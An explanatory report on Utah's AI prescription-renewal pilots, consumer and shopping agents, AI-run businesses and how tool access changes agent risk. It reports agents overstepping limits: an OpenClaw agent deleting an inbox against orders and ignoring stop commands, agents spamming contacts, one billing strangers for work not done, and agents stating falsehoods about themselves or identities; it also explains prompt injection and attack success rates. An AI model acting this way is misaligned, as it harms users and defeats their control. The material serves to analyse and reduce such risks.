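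### What a clean record can show

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, a small trial can easily have no serious events even if the true risk is too high.

Suppose each case has the same chance *p* of a serious event, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no events in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. For small values of *p*, the answer is very close to

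*p* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper limit at 95% confidence.

If Phase 1 ended with no serious event in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If Phase 2 added 1,000 more cases without an event, that limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without one. The true rate may well be far below these limits, but no one could establish that from the pilot's record alone.

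The rule also depends on someone noticing every event. Under the agreement, Doctronic must report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who collapses at home may be taken to a hospital that has never heard of the company.

Physician review also makes the record harder to interpret. If a physician stops a dangerous renewal in Phase 1, no harm follows and the record stays clean. The record therefore reflects the AI and the physician together, while Phase 3 would depend mostly on the AI. At the rates in the table, 65 renewals per 1,000 requests would go to a pharmacy even though a first reviewer would have wanted more information. A monthly sample of 5–10% would catch three to seven of them, probably after the patients had collected their pills.

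The disagreements are therefore more informative about the AI than the absence of incidents is. Doctronic analyzed them with a published scale of medical risk and rated the reported cases as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This suggests most of the 65 would have done little harm, although the company was rating its own system. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

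There is even less evidence about benefits. The state's status page mentions anecdotal reports of round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but the Office says it does not yet have robust evidence. Doctronic often cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. To show that the system reduces these deaths, the pilot would have to find that patients take their medicine more regularly after using it.

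### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the program to be suspended immediately, pending further discussion. They supported testing AI in medicine but argued that refills only look innocuous, because each one requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that assessment might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that they had learned of the program only after it went live, more than two months after the state signed the agreement.

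State officials refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), made these points:

- A licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program was already operating at the normal standard of care.
- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions.
- The system escalates complex or conflicting cases, and the state receives monthly reports and can cancel the pilot.
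- The board's role is advisory. Officials invited it to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and they also complained that members should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting.

The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because a physician's approval was the safeguard the board wanted. It is weaker against the objection itself, since Phase 1 is meant to find out whether the state can remove that safeguard. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the review in the current phase, but opposed letting an AI system approve renewals in later phases without a physician reviewing them at the time.

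Much of the dispute is about whether ordinary renewals are administrative work that slows down clinics, as the state describes them, or clinical decisions, as the board does. Both descriptions are probably true of some renewals. A covering doctor who clears forty refill requests at the end of the day may not reassess each patient, but someone needs to notice when a patient's kidneys have begun to fail. A fair comparison would measure how often the AI misses such a change and how often physicians do when handling renewals in their usual way. Phase 1 did not do this because it used the physicians as the standard.

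Relations seem to have improved since then. The Office has formed a joint working group with the board and a wider advisory group that includes clinicians and Mello.

### Access to health records

Doctronic's system can look up which prescriptions a patient has had, but it does not necessarily access the patient's electronic health record. On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) issued a memorandum on whether the system should be required to do so.

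According to the memorandum, the system could miss information in a patient's health record, such as recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy or a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The pharmacy database shows mainly which drugs the patient collected. The Office adds that many ordinary renewals rely on equally little information. Telehealth doctors often have no earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can give a limited emergency refill based on their own files.

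The Office then concedes that these comparisons are limited. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A patient's history also matters most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles.

It considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video visit.
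- **Option B** would make Doctronic recommend one or the other and record the reason if a patient declined.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

The Office recommended Option B because Option A would exclude some of the people the program is meant to help, since an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office also argued that Option A would be only modestly safer, because the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most and physicians review every renewal in Phase 1.

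Neither part of that safety argument is very strong. Physicians stop reviewing renewals before they go out when Phase 1 ends, and missing information would matter more from then on. The original list also seems to include drugs for which a patient's records matter, since the same memorandum proposes new precautions for some of them. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about three months and have current laboratory results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill, would need a recent blood test.

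The concern about access is more convincing. Someone without a doctor may have no record to retrieve and may stop taking a useful medicine if renewing it becomes too difficult. But Option A would still have let that person continue after a free video visit, so the strength of this concern depends largely on how many patients would refuse one. Option B would at least collect data on that.

The memorandum also proposed deleting a term of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice. The state's slides for the medical board later listed changes to the pilot, including improved requirements for health records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug.

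### The program expands

Utah has approved other pilots since Doctronic's. A comparison by the Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement with Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The system cannot renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the case to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists the companies as Nolla Health, which treats acne; August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions; and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. The last two pilots had not begun by October 8. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human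 review.

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can start a treatment. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The system then chooses from a pre-approved set of creams and other skin products. It does not treat severe acne. Choosing a first treatment is harder than continuing an old one, but a poorly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

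The newer agreements also have numerical targets:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start and renew acne treatments |
| Physician review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
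| Agreement needed | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

Nolla's targets come from the company's own account, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Besides meeting them, Nolla must have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state before each new stage. The company says two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one.

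Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement rate of 91% would miss both of the other companies' targets. Its 97% rate, which counts approval by either reviewer, would meet Nolla's target but not Legion's. Legion's first target is demanding, allowing at most four disagreements in 250 requests. The three programs may define agreement differently, so these comparisons don't prove that Doctronic's system is worse. A state should therefore set the definition and the pass mark before it sees the results.

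Meeting the requirement of no serious events would only limit how high their true rate could be. By the rule of three, the rate could still be up to 3% if none occurred in the first stage at Nolla, and up to 0.5% if none occurred in 600 patients.

Most of what is public so far about the autumn pilots is plans. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but that is the company's figure from before the pilot. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the new program includes outside evaluators, which would correct one of the main weaknesses of Doctronic's first results. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further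 proposals.

Federal law could still stop or reshape these programs. Utah can waive its own rules but not those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its system is a device that needs the agency's permission. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had approached the FDA.

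### Administrative work and unauthorized agents

Hospitals can also use AI for work that doesn't involve prescriptions. Slides from the State of Utah list several uses as already beneficial "when done well", including writing notes from a recorded visit, drafting documents and assigning billing codes. The slides give no measurements, so this is an official opinion, not a trial result. Some of the people consulted worried that such tools could become "just more EHR" (electronic health records), another system for busy staff to look after.

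A plain model can draft a note from a transcript for a doctor to correct. An agent could also file the note in the patient's record, submit the claim on the insurer's website and respond if the insurer rejects it. Mistakes in this paperwork are often less harmful than a wrong prescription, and staff can resubmit a claim. But a wrong diagnosis code may stay in the record and mislead the next clinician, so a hospital should count the errors that reach the record as well as the time the agent saves staff.

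Utah can supervise its pilots because it knows about them, but a hospital has no such control over an agent that an employee sets up without permission. For example, a clerk with a backlog of insurance forms might let a personal agent use the hospital's system through the clerk's own login. Patient data could pass to a company that has no contract with the hospital, and the hospital's log would list every action under the clerk's name. If the agent entered a wrong allergy, an investigator might never learn that software had done it. A hospital that banned such agents would probably also need to offer staff an approved tool that does the job if the forms still took all evening.

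## Agents in daily life, from messages to purchases

Many consumer agents act through their user's accounts, as the hospital clerk's agent would, so they can reach whatever the user can, such as email, a shopping account or the apps on a phone. Physicians checked every renewal at the start of Utah's pilot, but someone who sets up an agent at home usually has no one checking its actions and may learn of a mistake only after the agent has made it.

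### What people hand over

OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent for reading and sending messages. Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* describes it as a personal assistant that runs on the owner's devices. By February 2026 it was so popular in Silicon Valley that people called similar programs "claws", among them ZeroClaw, IronClaw and PicoClaw. The owner can leave it running day and night on a small computer at home. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had it compile and send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

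The AI company Perplexity offers a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log into a user's shopping accounts and place orders, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, could search the web and fill in forms. When OpenAI released it in January 2025, the company had trained it to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and to hand the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details. These safeguards are only as reliable as the model's training, unless the harness also enforces them.

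Phone agents do much the same with apps. *AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that looks at the screen and taps on it. The researchers tried it on messaging, transactions and jobs that involve several apps or devices, and on tasks for older people and people with impaired vision.

Companies are selling booking agents to patients and clinics. *Ferry Health Emerges from Stealth with $9M to Automate Patient Appointment Scheduling* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Ferry Health's assistant finds doctors and makes appointments for patients. Amazon's product answers the clinic's phone. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that since November it can handle several requests in one call, at any hour, without staff. An Amazon director said that, according to health systems, up to 60% of calls are about routine matters such as appointments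 and refills. Both reports cover product launches, so they contain no results.

Assistants such as Xiaomi's Xiao Ai and Huawei's Xiaoyi also control home devices, where speed matters because half a minute is too long to wait for a lamp to turn on. In tests, the plan-reuse system of Li and colleagues removed about 93% of the delay, but it misjudged whether a request was familiar about one time in twenty. The user only has to wait if the system fails to recognize a familiar request, but the assistant may carry out the wrong plan if the system treats a new request as familiar. These figures date from 2024, and newer models may well be faster.

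### Programmed interfaces and screens

An agent can operate a service in two ways. One is through an application programming interface (API), which accepts structured requests from other software, such as the dentist agent's request to move a booking. Zhu and Cai consider APIs the most legible way for an agent to act, because each call names an operation and its inputs. The service can check who is calling, reject a badly formed request, record it and return a clear result. The harness can also hold every call to a delete tool for approval, without working out what action the model is taking.

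The other way is through the screen. The model receives a screenshot, chooses where to tap or what to type, then receives a new screenshot. This can work with almost any app or website a person can use, even if its owner has never built an interface for agents. That is a big advantage on phones because, as Fan and colleagues point out, outside developers can't reach an app's internal interfaces directly.

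But more can go wrong. Fan and colleagues list taps that miss their target, random variation in the model's output, and errors that build up over a long task. Suppose each tap is right 98% of the time and the agent can't recover from a wrong one. A 20-tap task then succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). At 99.5% per tap, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures are pessimistic, because agents can often notice a wrong screen and go back, but they show why small gains in accuracy matter so much.

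Supervision is also harder. When an agent asks to tap a point on the screen, the harness can't determine from the request alone whether the button there is "Cancel" or "Buy now". To require approval for purchases, the harness has to interpret the screen, and it can get that wrong too. If a service offers both an API and a screen interface, the API is therefore usually the better choice for actions that are hard to undo.

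Early agents were very poor at using screens, as the original results of two benchmarks cited by Zhu and Cai show. On WebArena, which uses websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. On OSWorld, which uses desktop computers, the best agent completed less than 12.2%, while people completed 72.4%. These scores are now out of date, since the agents that finished paid freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 tests also worked through the screen.

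Consistency is a separate problem. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, which tests agents on service tasks they carry out with tools. Its results show that a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it has to succeed every time. Someone who has an agent order the groceries every week needs it to succeed every time, and a single success rate doesn't measure that.

### OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

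Summer Yue is director of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had been using OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a post in which she called this a "toy inbox". In February 2026 she tried OpenClaw on her real inbox.

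Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent began to wipe her inbox anyway. It kept going after Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down there. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

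Yue blamed the size of her real inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Çıtak reports that Yue's instruction to wait was lost when the context window filled up and the harness compressed the history. This fits with the weeks of success, since a small inbox might never have filled the window. The explanation is still tentative, because Yue had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in OpenClaw's files, and said she might have missed one. Compression also doesn't fully explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because those were new messages. The harness may not have passed them to the model until a batch of deletions had finished.

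Whatever the cause, Yue's only safeguard was a sentence in the prompt. If OpenClaw had been able to read the mail but not delete it, or if the harness had held each deletion for approval, losing that sentence would have done no harm. She called it a "rookie mistake", which seems harsh. She had first tried the agent on an unimportant inbox, which is good practice, but that inbox was too small to show what would happen when the context window ran out.

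After Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and also messaged random contacts. An owner can sometimes restore deleted mail from a backup, but can't take back a message the recipient has already read. An agent that can do both may therefore need stricter limits on sending than on deleting.

These two cases show that such incidents can happen even to technically skilled owners who are paying attention. They are no guide to how often such incidents happen, because nobody has counted the inboxes that OpenClaw tidied without a problem.

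### Agents that bargain for people

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a small market in which agents traded employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

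Anthropic also used the project to test whether a better model gets better deals. It ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In that version and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

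The participants didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They could see the outcomes of all four markets when they answered. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars, but the result still suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of a shopping agent. A better test would be to compare the agent's prices with those the buyer or another agent could get for the same item.

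Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Asking the owner before closing the deal would have prevented the duplicate purchase, and Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents without such checks.

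Overall, the market worked well, and 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade cheap goods with each other, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. A retailer's agent would have much more reason to mislead a customer's agent, or to hide instructions in a product description.

### Agents that run shops

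An agent that runs a shop has to keep prices, stock and promises consistent for months, while some of its customers try to cheat it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-known trial, an office shop in San Francisco run by a version of Claude named Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling metal cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

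For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, a customer database, a web browser and access to the cost of each item. By December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had mostly disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Previously, it had just offered a low price and an optimistic date.

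A second agent, acting as Claudius's chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which is a reason to doubt any design in which a model's only supervisor is another instance of the same model.

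People could still fool the improved shop's agents. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system, they got it to give away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to ask a person before buying anything, which limited how much its mistakes could cost.

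Andon Labs has since opened a real store in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. In August, Luna became known as the first AI manager to fire someone, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but had to be reminded of it. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, after several warnings, and that people reviewed it and carried it out. The headlines therefore overstated the agent's authority. In September, Slashdot summarized an SFGATE report that found the store without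 customers and losing money fast.

Other trials have removed most of the human checks. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. When email providers blocked one agent, which ran on Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Another agent, which ran on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost all the agents paused their own loops for most of the trial.

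Andon Labs published a more careful version on December 5, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money:

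| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The ranking is by profit, and Astra came first because it did very little. An agent that left the money in the bank would have beaten all three. Fable was the only one that sold steadily, but it spent too much on advertising. Its funeral programs brought in $338, more than any other product Faisal mentions, yet Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows this business lost $503. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11.

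The losses also don't include the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, that cost was about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else.

The models also differed in ways that matter for ordinary errands. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Fable refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf, and filed 21 requests for human help. Neon's approach finishes an errand with fewer interruptions, but its user could later have to explain a false statement to a bank. People choosing an agent to fill in forms would benefit from knowing what it does when it lacks a required answer.

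Three days is a short time to build a business from nothing, and the holiday season may have distorted demand, so the trial doesn't show that agents can't run a shop that already has customers. Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that sold nothing, ends with an average of about $15,500. The task probably explains part of the gap, since a vending machine needs no new business idea. Real customers are also harder to please than simulated ones, just as real users of medical chatbots did worse than the models that stood in for them.

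### Whether websites and clinics have to admit agents

An agent that shops for someone depends on stores allowing it access. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, which violated Amazon's terms of service. The customers had asked the assistant to do this, but Amazon had not agreed. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

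The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet from Amazon's store, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs. An appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that it was the first federal appeals court to address how the Act applies to AI agents. The court held that the person using the assistant is the one who accesses the website, so Perplexity wasn't entering Amazon's computers and didn't need permission.

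The ruling is a limited victory for agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the panel noted the limits of its holding. The decision makes it harder to treat a customer's agent as a hacker, but it does not oblige any shop to serve that agent. The case continues in the lower court, and Amazon said it remained confident.

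Both companies have a reasonable argument. Perplexity defends internet users' right to choose any AI they want, and it is hard to see why a customer may click "Buy" by hand but not through software. Amazon argues, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, that Comet degrades the shopping experience, creates privacy vulnerabilities, and forces Amazon to filter out ad views by software before charging advertisers. Much of the conflict would be easier to settle if agents had to identify themselves. Shops could then exclude agents from their advertising figures or watch them more closely. But shops could also block agents more easily, which gives developers a reason not to identify them.

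Clinics face the same choice. In October 2026, the booking service Zocdoc invited AI agents to make appointments for patients. Its chief executive called this a "contrarian move" because much of the industry remains wary of agents (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects patients' agents to come anyway and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

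Clinics have more reason than shops to be careful with agents, because they can't simply add more appointments. Patients in large US cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according to a 2025 survey that Kayser cites. An agent could hold several slots while its owner decides, or check for cancellations every minute, and patients without an agent would wait longer. Limiting how many slots each patient can hold would address the first problem without shutting agents out. Blocking agents may not work for long, since one that can speak could phone the clinic instead, where Amazon's agent might take the call.

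## How access to tools changes what can go wrong

A plain model can do serious harm, for instance through bad medical advice, but only if a person acts on what it says. If it gives someone the wrong date for a dentist appointment, they may notice the mistake before relying on it. An agent with access to the clinic's booking system can move the appointment to the wrong day itself, and someone then has to discover the error and correct it.

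When a model can use tools, a small misreading can alter data, change who has access to it, or start an irreversible process. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this "action amplification" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. But the possible damage grows with an agent's access, and Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which the company would have rejected without discussion a year earlier. Risk can therefore rise even as failures become rarer. If failures became ten times rarer but the average one did a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage would be ten times higher.

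The same damage can also have different causes. Suppose an agent sends a client list to the wrong company. It may have confused two addresses, or mistaken text in a stranger's email for an instruction. Or it may have chosen to use that company's service to finish sooner, although nobody had asked it to. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, make a similar distinction between malfunction, misuse and misalignment, though their "misuse" also covers users who ask for something harmful themselves. The right remedy depends on the cause. A more accurate model would confuse fewer addresses, but it wouldn't necessarily be harder to manipulate.

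### Mistakes that build up over a task

Small error rates grow over any long task, as they do with a phone agent's taps. If the steps are independent and each is right with probability *p*, all *n* are right with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time would therefore fail about two in five 50-step tasks.

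Real agents often do better because they repair errors, as Coscientist did with its heating command. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective reliability per step is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If an agent gets 99% of steps right at first and repairs 80% of its errors, its success rate per step is 99.8%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. Repair may be one reason agents in the Center for AI Safety's tests were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. The simple formula, which leaves out repair, would predict a steep decline, at least if longer projects need more steps.

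Agents can also do worse than a test of single steps suggests, because one error often causes others. Suppose an agent opens the wrong patient's record at step 3. The record goes into the context window, and the agent may then carry out steps 4 to 50 flawlessly on the wrong patient. Each of those steps would pass if checked alone. The formula already counts a single error as a failure, so linked errors don't lower the 61%, but they make errors harder to notice and repair, and they make each failure more harmful. If the agent could repair only 20% of its errors instead of 80%, its chance of completing the 50 steps would fall from 90% to 67%.

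Errors can also be linked across tasks. An office that runs an agent a thousand times may see no failures for weeks and then forty in a day because a situation the agent misunderstands keeps coming up. Multiplying the reliabilities of individual steps can't predict such clusters. Running whole tasks many times, under conditions as varied as those in real use, is more useful.

### Actions that nobody can undo

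An agent can repair an error only if the action can be undone. Suppose five of a task's 50 steps are irreversible, such as sending a message or making a payment, and the agent repairs every error in the other 45. At 99% reliability per step, about 5% of tasks would include an error it cannot undo (1 − 0.99⁵). Extra checks are therefore most useful on those five steps, and checking all 50 equally would waste most of the effort.

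Developers can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. An agent can move email to a trash folder instead of deleting it, save a message as a draft, or edit a copy of a file. For the risks that remain, Kasneci and Kasneci propose that the system carry out low-risk actions automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification of high-risk ones.

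An action's risk depends on its circumstances. A refundable purchase can be reversed only if someone notices it before the return period ends. A leak of private information can't be reversed, so read access can be dangerous in an agent that can also send messages, even if it can't change any records.

The evidence for limiting irreversible actions comes mostly from individual cases, such as Summer Yue's deleted emails and the payments that Claudius could not make without a person. These cases show why such limits matter, but not how much harm the limits prevent in ordinary use. A developer could measure that by giving one group of users an agent that deletes files and another an agent that moves them to the trash, then counting the files each group loses.

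### Results that look sound because a tool ran

Tools usually make an agent more accurate, as the studies of clinical calculators showed, but they can also make its wrong answers more convincing. Someone who asks a plain model for the price of a boiler may suspect the model made it up. If an agent gives the same price with a link to the manufacturer's website, most people will believe it, even though the page may be three years old or describe a different boiler.

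Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a conclusion seems authoritative because of a retrieved document that doesn't support it. They also describe "uncertainty laundering", in which a result's uncertainty is left out when the result goes into a polished document. For example, an agent comparing three boilers might find two prices and estimate the third, then put all three in a spreadsheet where the estimate looks just like the other prices. In Crucible Bench, an agent whose tool had rejected half its calculations still submitted an energy to two decimal places.

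Experience with an agent can make this worse, because users become more confident each time it works, even if they have seen too few cases to know how often it fails. If an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 200, a user who carefully checks the first 50 has a 78% chance of finding none. That user might reasonably stop checking and then miss a serious error when it occurs.

As a remedy, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that systems show the exact passages behind a claim, separate evidence from inference, date the material they retrieve and point out sources that conflict. They also say the system should decline to answer when the evidence is weak. This is sensible advice, but their article is a perspective piece and doesn't test it. It may not be enough, because some of the research they cite finds that people often accept incorrect recommendations from AI and that adding explanations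 doesn't reliably correct this. A list of sources that nobody opens could even make readers more confident in a wrong answer. For numbers, the harness can do some of the checking by comparing each figure in the answer with the logged tool results and marking any that don't match.

### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

The user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of tool calls all share one context window. The harness can label each part, and developers train models to give the labels different authority, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from other text. Prompt injection happens when the model follows instructions in a web page, email or file as if the user had written them.

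A plain model can also follow instructions planted in a document that a user pastes in, but the usual result is a bad answer. An agent may have access to email, files and a bank card, and it reads far more material that its user has never seen. Whoever planted the instructions can use that access without breaking into the user's accounts, because the agent is already logged in.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that prompt injection is more than an ordinary software bug because it shows that many AI systems can't reliably tell data from instructions. Developers can usually fix an ordinary bug with a patch. They can make this confusion much rarer, but it is hard to prove that no text will ever cause it.

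How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes part of the system card (Anthropic's report on abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes tests of models in 19 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, about 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview.

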